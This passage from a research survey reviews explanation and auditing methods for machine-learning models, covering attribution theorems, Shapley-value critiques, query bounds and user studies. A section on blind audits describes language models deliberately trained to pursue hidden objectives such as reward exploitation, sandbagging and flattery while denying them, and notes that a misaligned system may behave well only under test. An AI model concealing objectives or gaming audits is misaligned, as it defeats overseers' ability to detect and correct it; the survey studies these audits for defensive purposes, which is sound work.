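Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI using only their answers. They told each model that someone had baked a cake, gave an expert's true opinion of it in stars, and asked what the expert would say, with options such as "not amazing". They fitted the answers to a formula from research on human politeness that weighs telling the truth, being kind, and appearing to balance the two. The models' weights shifted in the expected direction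 when the prompt told them to be informative or kind, and shifted further than people's did under similar instructions.

The models could still have a stable objective. "Do what the prompt asks" is an objective too, and a reward function that takes the prompt as an input could include it. But then weights estimated under one prompt are of little use for predicting behaviour under another, which reduces the main advantage of knowing the objective. The formula also considers only three goals, so it would count any other motive as one of them.

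In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes to a clearly stated goal square. Its moves became less accurate in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent really were heading for the goal.

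The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key.

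An IRL method applied to these runs would probably give keys a positive reward. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the agent had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the goal in the prompt. So either the agent has a second, weaker goal, or it has one goal and makes a particular kind of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between goals and irrationality.

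A model's activations can help explain some of its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the agent's picture of the maze from its activations. The resulting map was blurred but placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map, so many apparent failures may come from a poor picture of the maze rather than a different goal. The 58% figure probably overstates how many do, since even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right by chance.

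Experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle, but Arghal and colleagues note that this requires strong assumptions. The agent must see its whole environment, pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the investigator must be free to design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also warn that a system with the wrong goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals.

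An investigator can still treat an inferred reward as a hypothesis and test its predictions. A reward for keys would predict many of this agent's detours in mazes with keys. If the detours come from an association between keys and games, the agent should also detour to a useless coin or treasure chest, but not to an unfamiliar object in the same place.

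## What has been proved about these methods

An experiment shows how an explanation method performed on particular systems, while a proof can cover every model of a given kind, including models nobody has built, as long as its assumptions hold. Most of the theorems about explanation methods rule out guarantees that users often take for granted.

### Attributions and behaviour near an input

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing for any method with two properties:

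- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average over the baseline, as the efficiency axiom requires of Shapley values.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, the average score is 0.4, and one applicant scores 0.5. Completeness fixes the attribution of income at +0.1, whatever the rest of the function looks like. One model might give slightly richer applicants a higher score than hers while another gives them a lower one, and the scores of people with very different incomes can keep both averages at 0.4. A small pay rise would then help her under one model and hurt her under the other, although income has the same attribution in both.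 Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because a model that ignores all features but one is also a sum of separate functions.

Now suppose an investigator uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Take her lowest success rate over all rising models and her lowest over all falling models. The theorem implies that

lowest rate (rising) + lowest rate (falling) ≤ 1

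She could get 0.5 + 0.5 by tossing a coin. The same limit applies to any two behaviours she wants to tell apart, such as an output that depends on the feature and one that doesn't.

The proof assumes that the class of models includes functions that behave one way near the input and another way further away, as neural networks can, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It therefore doesn't cover linear models, or yes-or-no features like those in the loan model, although the +0.05 for a postcode that made no difference to an applicant's score was a similar failure. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, and they are reliable for small enough changes.

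This worst-case result shows that misleading pairs of models exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they put the share of attributions with the wrong sign at x = 1 between 25% and 50%. This seems to require a baseline that averages about zero, a condition they do not state. With n = 2 and a baseline of 0.8, which meets their stated conditions, the sign would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

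They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether a small increase in a feature would raise the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

SHAP failed partly because the test treated the sign of a SHAP value as the direction of the feature's effect. In a linear model, the value depends on how far the feature is above or below its average, so an applicant with below-average income gets a negative value for income even if more income would help her. SHAP would therefore have been wrong about half the time on a linear model too. Integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because a feature is then never below its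 baseline. The test is a fair check on how people commonly use SHAP values, but it understates what a careful investigator could infer from them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing the question first and then querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature within a range of width δ ever changes the output by ε or more. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, a change of ε at one point implies smaller changes all around it, which random queries can find. With n queries, the chance of detecting the change is

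1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. For L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five queries give a 92% chance. If ten features can change together, the investigator needs roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%, because the share of combinations that reveal the change shrinks exponentially as features are added.

### No method is best for every neighbourhood

Explanation methods look less different if each is treated as fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour around one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all do this with a linear model. They differ in which inputs they cover and in whether the linear model has to match the system's outputs or its slopes. Five of the eight are:

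| Method | Inputs covered | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Copies with random features removed, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Copies with random features removed, weighted by the Shapley formula | Outputs |
| Gradients | Inputs a tiny distance away | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with random noise added | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Points between the baseline and the input | Slopes |

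Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Han and colleagues proved that, however well a linear surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. This is because every linear model is wrong by at least d on some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input has an error at least that large.

In the loan model, d is 0.1. If a surrogate is exactly right for the applicant with I, L and P all equal to 1, and for everyone who differs from her in one feature, it predicts a score of −0.3 for someone with none of the three advantages. That person's true score is 0.1.

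This theorem doesn't show that a surrogate is inaccurate near the case it explains, since the neighbourhood where it does badly may be far away. It also doesn't imply any error when the system is linear, because d is then zero. Han and colleagues use this exception to check methods. If the system is simple enough, a good method should recover it exactly. LIME's standard software for tables can fail this check because it divides features into ranges, which can reduce a linear model's coefficients to zero in the surrogate.

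Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue informally that, where a system's outputs curve, a linear surrogate's error inside the neighbourhood has a minimum proportional to the square of the neighbourhood's radius. Halving the radius therefore cuts that minimum to a quarter. For tree surrogates, they give a bound on the error that halves only when the tree gains one level for each feature that matters locally. With ten such features, the tree needs about 1,000 times as many leaves.

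A global surrogate can sometimes reproduce a system's outputs exactly. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree with identical outputs. Such a tree may be far too large to read. They also showed that deciding whether a given tree gives the same output as a forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large case.

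*The Query Channel* (2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Rao that any surrogate much simpler than its system must make errors. Simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the outputs. If a short program could reproduce all of the system's outputs, the system would be simple by the same measure. The theorem doesn't identify which inputs cause the errors, so they could be inputs that never come up.

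*The Query Channel* adds that methods such as LIME may be unable to find a simple explanation even when one exists, because each query provides limited information. For example, 26 yes-or-no answers are too few to identify which five of 100 features matter, because they can distinguish only about 67 million possibilities and there are about 75 million such sets. Noisy answers carry less information, so more are needed.

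### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva made a different criticism of Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the other features. They proved that, for the same decision, an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero exact Shapley value while a relevant feature has a value of zero.

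An invented lender that sets interest rates shows how this happens:

| | Outside postcode A | In postcode A |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 8% | 4% |
| High income | 5% | 5% |

For an applicant with high income in postcode A, high income alone guarantees a rate of 5%, so postcode is irrelevant. Suppose half of all applicants have high income and half live in postcode A, independently. Setting income to the applicant's value first lowers the expected rate from the average of 5.5% to 5%, and setting postcode then changes nothing. Setting postcode first lowers the expected rate to 4.5%, and setting income then raises it to 5%. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two orders, so income gets zero and postcode gets −0.5 points.

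*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant's rate and the average rate among the features. Income's value is zero because it averages two real effects in opposite directions. This is a sound defence of the zero, but it implies that nobody should use Shapley values to decide which features determined an output.

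The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the quantity it divides. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws entirely to v(S), the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) replaces it with a version based on the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power. If v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, income gets 1 in the interest-rate example and postcode gets 0. However, confirming a guarantee by queries means trying every combination of values for the remaining features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common the misleading functions are, so the critique doesn't provide an error rate for ordinary use.

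Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when two features carry nearly the same information, no method can rank every feature, match each model, and keep the same ranking when developers retrain. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features of the pair, so a ranking that matches each model has to change between them. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their paper wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but their central argument is short and easy to check. The result matters less for auditors than they claim, because an auditor usually studies one deployed model, and a ranking can be correct for that model.

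### The cost of exact Shapley values

If features are independent, calculating SHAP values is as hard as calculating a model's average output, according to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020). One half of the proof follows from completeness, the property that SHAP values add up to the model's output minus its average output. Anyone who could calculate the SHAP values quickly could therefore subtract their sum from the output to get the average.

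Calculating the average is easy for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and common neural networks, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. No known algorithm can count them in reasonable time for every large formula.

How missing features are replaced also affects how hard Shapley values are to calculate. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that for some large collections of decision trees, including those built with XGBoost, the exact values can be calculated quickly with independent replacement, but the calculation is NP-hard with conditional replacement. For neural networks, the calculation is hard even when the replacement values come from a single baseline input.

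Whether TreeSHAP is exact therefore depends on the version of SHAP. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* reports that the algorithm published in 2020 was incorrect as stated for the original, conditional definition. The paper also proves that no correction can make the algorithm both fast and exact when the probabilities come directly from a dataset's records, unless #P-hard problems are easy. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) found a fast method for decision trees under the stronger assumption that features form a chain in which each depends only on the one before.

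These results concern exact values in the worst case. For any model whose score lies between 0 and 1, averaging 10,000 random draws of a feature's contribution estimates, to within about 0.02, its SHAP value under independent replacement. Uncertainty about the population may be the harder problem. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) proves that finding a feature's largest SHAP value over a range of possible populations is NP-hard even for decision trees.

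### Finding a rare bias by queries

Suppose a system relies on a protected attribute, a proxy or an irrelevant cue for one input in 10,000, and an investigator would recognise this bias if she saw it. The chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 queries. She therefore needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the bias at least once, or about 30,000 pairs if she can recognise it only by comparing two versions of an input.

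The same arithmetic gives the "rule of three", which *Bellman Language Models* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). After n queries with no failure, the investigator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This assumes that her queries resemble the inputs the system gets in use and that she chose n in advance.

A tester who checks the results as she goes and stops when she likes needs a more cautious bound. The bound in *CITE* (2026) holds for every possible unseen outcome at every stopping time. At its usual settings for 95% confidence, 30,000 clean queries rule out any single unseen outcome more common than about one in 2,500. But 100 different rare failures, each with a probability of one in 10,000, could together affect 1% of inputs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore bounds the combined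 probability of all the types of failure that testers haven't yet seen.

A good guess about where to look saves far more queries than a better formula. If all the affected inputs come from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and one in 100 inputs from that group is affected, about 300 queries to the group are enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to untried prompts. Its forecasts worked well in tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts, but they aren't guarantees, because they depend on the pattern continuing.

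*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that an investigator who knows only a system's answers to her queries must query every possible input to be sure it never misbehaves. If she skips even one, she can't tell a system that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves only on that input.

### Companies that change a system after an audit

Query counts assume that the system stays the same. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company could widen the gap in approval rates after an audit while keeping its answers on every case the auditor had checked. The increase is at least

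(N − B)/s

where B is the number of cases the auditor can check, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap.

Suppose the invented lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and approves 400 from X and 100 from Y. It could widen the gap by approving the other 600 from X and rejecting the 100 from Y, so N is 700. Even if the auditor picks the best 200 cases to check, the lender can raise the gap by 50 percentage points, from 30 to 80.

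The calculation assumes that the company knows which cases the auditor checked and can build a model that gives whatever answers the company wants on the rest. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with real classifiers, companies could cheat less than the calculation allows for. An auditor could also keep sending the deployed system new cases that the company can't recognise as audit cases.

How an auditor chooses which cases to test matters only if she knows something about the model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) shows that no strategy beats random sampling when a model can fit any pattern of answers, because the auditor can learn nothing about the remaining answers from those she has seen. For more limited classes of model, *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) identifies an optimal strategy.

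A company can also help an auditor check its claims. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the company does most of the evaluation of its model and the auditor checks a small part. To verify a claimed rate to within a margin g, the auditor needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g, while ordinary sampling needs a number proportional to 1/g². For a margin of one percentage point, the auditor needs 100 times fewer evaluations, ignoring constant factors.

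### Guarantees that depend on a simple model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked when a local explanation narrows down what a system could be. They started with every model the system might be, given its output on one input, and kept only those with the same explanation as the system. They called the explanation informative if the remaining set was less flexible than the original one, as measured by how well its models can fit random labels.

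For example, a system's outputs might follow a straight line apart from tiny, steep ripples. The slope at one input then reflects only the ripple there, not the line. By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the system could be any smooth function, and SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. SHAP values and anchors become informative if the tree's depth is limited, and counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

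Requiring an explanation to narrow down the possible models is a demanding standard. A counterfactual gives a rejected applicant the model's output for only one other input, which barely narrows them down, but that may be what she wanted to know.

A developer who can inspect a model can prove that a decision tree has only four levels, or that a network's output never changes faster than a certain rate. An outsider can't establish either from queries alone, because a sudden jump could lie between the inputs she tried. But she can ask the developer for a proof, and use these theorems to decide which properties it should cover. The theorems don't provide an error rate for the models that companies actually train, because that rate depends on which functions training tends to produce.

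## Tests on systems whose bias or reasoning is known in advance

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks wrong, a person inspecting it can't tell whether the model is flawed or the explanation method has misdescribed a sound model. To avoid this problem, researchers build a model with a known flaw, confirm that the model relies on it, apply the explanation method and score how clearly the explanation reveals the flaw. This is the most direct test available, because it compares an explanation with the right answer rather than with another explanation or with what seems plausible. In most of these tests, "bias" means reliance on an irrelevant cue.

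A method that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones. Researchers usually plant a single strong cue and control everything else, but a natural flaw may be weak or spread over many features.

### Establishing the right answer

One way to get a known answer is to generate data from a formula and train a model on it. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark with synthetic and real datasets, warns that the model may not follow the formula. Suppose the outcome depends on features A and B, but the model learns to predict it from C and D, which correlate with A and B. An explanation that names C and D is correct about the model, but a test based on the formula would mark it wrong.

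*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic dataset with a hand-written model, so the correct attributions are known for certain. However, hand-written models may not behave like trained ones. Researchers can also train a model in the usual way and determine by experiment what it relies on, for example by adding a cue to many inputs and counting how often the output changes.

### Heat maps of networks with random weights

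A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should differ from an explanation of a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test heat maps for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after.

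The maps from plain gradients changed substantially when layers of the network were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while passing the rest back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

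The signs of the integrated gradients attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the input image stayed visible in the attribution map. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the bird's shape appears in the map even if the gradients are noise.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps.

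A method that fails these tests can't help a developer find mistakes in what a network has learned. Passing them proves much less, because a method that generated new random noise for every network would also pass.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps for a random network looked clearly different. So guided backpropagation responds to what a network has learned in some tasks, but in an ordinary photograph of one bird, a user still can't tell whether its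 map reflects the network or just the bird.

### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

Developers often want explanations to reveal problems they haven't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations do this. They cite a real network meant to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray.

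They planted three cues in training images: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, for example, they added the tag to every image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

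The correct heat map for a flawed network highlights only the tag. The table shows how closely the heat maps of images with the tag resembled that map, on a scale of visual similarity where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Bone age: flawed network | Bone age: clean network | Dog breeds: flawed network | Dog breeds: clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
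| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag both for flawed networks and for clean networks that ignore it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of clean networks were slightly closer than those of flawed networks to what would be expected if only the tag mattered. A highlighted tag therefore gives a developer little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

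A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On such images from the bone-age task, the similarity between maps of flawed and clean networks was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning. On their own scale, however, values below 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so for those three methods the flawed and clean networks did produce different maps. But a developer has only one network and doesn't know what its map would look like if it were clean.

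Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) studied those differences in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each of three cues, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether its network was flawed, and tested it on explanations from networks not used in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

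The classifier was right 72–83% of the time with heat maps and 80–89% of the time with lists of the training images that most influenced an output. With heat maps for images that lacked the cue but came from the class associated with it, the classifier was still right 84–90% of the time. Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a flaw even when people can't see it. But the classifier learned from 140 networks labelled as flawed or clean for that cue, and anyone able to produce those would already know what to look for.

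Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, and some of the 200 participants knew that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Evidence shown | Sound classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, with warning |
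|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Participants rejected the flawed classifier only when they had both a warning and TCAV, a method that scores how much a network relies on a concept the user names. The researchers conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. That is true if success means rejection, but heat maps and concept scores lowered the flawed classifier's median rating by a point. Participants who saw influential training images gave the flawed and sound classifiers the same rating, so the images didn't help them tell the two apart.

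### Scoring methods on the same task

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compared nine methods in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They trained a network to identify invented bird species from silhouettes, then removed one part of a bird at a time, such as its wings. The correct importance of each part is how much the network's output drops when that part is removed. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the network had already seen this kind of input. They also turned the outlines into time series and built a separate data table with three features.

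Their main score scales the correct importances and the method's importances so that each set adds up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values for each component. A perfect explanation scores 1.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
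| RISE (random masking) | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| LORE (local rules) | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

No method did well on all three kinds of data. LIME distinguished the bird from the background very well (0.93, where chance is 0.5) but was the worst at dividing importance among the bird's parts.

Some of these scores depend more on the design of the test than on the quality of the method. For the table, the right answer is the change in output when a feature falls by a hundredth of its range. A gradient measures nearly the same thing, so its score of 0.98 is expected. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP instead compare the input with an all-zero baseline.

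In the loan model, consider the applicant with high income, low debt and the right postcode. Removing each advantage on its own lowers her score by 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, while her exact Shapley values with an all-zero baseline are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. When each set is scaled to add up to 1, their similarity is 0.92, so even exact Shapley values would get less than full marks in a test that treats the drops in score as the correct answer.

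Kernel SHAP's score of 0.01 on time series must have another explanation, which may be its settings. It treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, although neighbouring steps trace the same part of the bird. On silhouettes, it used only 25 samples per explanation. The benchmark is therefore a fair guide to what a user would get with these settings, but a poor guide to what each method could achieve.

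One such setting is whether Kernel SHAP explains a model's probability or its log-odds. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tests language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options and write no text. It includes 86 cases with planted logical rules, some of which apply if either of two triggers is present. Kernel SHAP recovered the interaction between the triggers in 57–82% of these either-or cases when it explained the probability, and in 89–100% when it explained the log-odds. Switching to log-odds required no extra queries.

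One trigger may already push the probability close to 1. If one trigger gives 99% and both give 99.99%, the second adds less than one percentage point but raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2. For rules that need both triggers, the two scales performed about equally well. Log-odds are therefore worth trying when an auditor is looking for duplicated cues, though this evidence comes from one benchmark by a single researcher.

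Methods can also explain some changes better than others. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) edited single emotional words in texts and checked whether attributions identified the internal features of a model that caused its output to change. The attributions did better than chance when a word was inserted, but not when one was removed.

### When methods disagree

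In practice, a user doesn't know how the system actually reached its output and may get conflicting explanations of it. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022. An easy way to measure it is to count how many features two methods share in, for example, their lists of the five most important. This can understate the conflict, because two methods can produce the same five features but differ on whether each raises or lowers the output.

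One reply is that methods give different results because they measure different things, so 0.4 and 0.2 can both be correct values for the contribution of the loan applicant's postcode. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see their results as support for Han and colleagues' theorem that no method is best for every neighbourhood.

The reply is correct but applies only to methods that calculate their own quantity accurately. Two runs of LIME with different random samples are supposed to estimate the same quantity, but their results can differ. A heat map that stays the same when the network's weights are random gives no information about what the network learned. Users also need to know what each method measures, which a chart of feature importances rarely shows.

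Explanation methods can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT all scored 0.38 on the silhouettes, probably because all three work backwards through the network in similar ways. A user who compared them could have mistaken their shared error for confirmation. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, which would be a better check.

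### Blind audits of language models

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can mislead investigators by building a biased classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. A language model might similarly hide an objective when people ask about it.

In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what its developers planted. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. It also describes a 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues in which querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

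Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare techniques. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways.

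The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model for each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
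| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the audits where raw text was available, the agent never used it.

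One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company. The agent rarely tested for this without prompting. But when it had the model write the user's next message, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted it. This tool worked because it gave the agent a hypothesis to test, which the heat maps did not do for unsuspected cues.

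On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that relied on access to the models' internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Adjusting activations towards honesty hurt the audits because models admitted to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit, and the agent followed these false leads.

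These figures measure the agent's skill as well as the evidence, so they don't refute the argument by Casper and colleagues that rigorous audits need more than query access. In one case, the internals of a model that cheated on programming tests showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent had this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used the clue.

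The agent's success depended heavily on how the flaw was planted. With raw text, it succeeded in 83–87% of audits of models trained on documents, probably in part because the models reproduced descriptions of themselves from those documents. For models trained on conversations and with the stronger training against confession, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Natural flaws are unlikely to come with thousands of documents describing them, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often an audit would find one.

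Even that figure may be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more diffuse. The scoring also doesn't count the agent's wrong guesses, which would be false accusations in a real audit. But developers don't usually train a model to deny its flaws, so some natural flaws should be easier to find than the ones trained in on purpose.

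## Experiments and surveys with the people who use explanations

An explanation can contain the right information and still not help the person who reads it. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers usually give participants the same system with different explanations, or with none, and compare what participants do. They measure four main outcomes.

| Outcome | Question about the loan model |
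|---|---|
| Simulatability | Can people predict which applicants the lender will approve? |
| Decision quality | Do people choose more reliable borrowers with the model's help? |
| Error detection | Do people notice when the model rejects a reliable borrower? |
| Trust | How confident are people in the model? |

An explanation that helps people predict a model's output may not help them make better decisions. A loan officer who knows that a lender's model approves only people with high income in postcode A can predict every decision. But the rule doesn't tell her whether people outside postcode A repay their loans, so she may never catch a mistake. If an explanation makes her trust the model more, her decisions will improve only if the model is better than she is. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared tasks in which people predict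 an AI's output with tasks in which they make the decision themselves, and warns against substituting the first kind for the second.

### How many papers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI report no test on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract, excluding reviews and papers not in English. Only 253 of them also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

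This is probably an undercount. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "participants". Suh and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. In that review the share was much higher, with one paper in five including a test with users.

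Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and in some tests participants only said whether they found the method explainable or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

### Simple and transparent models

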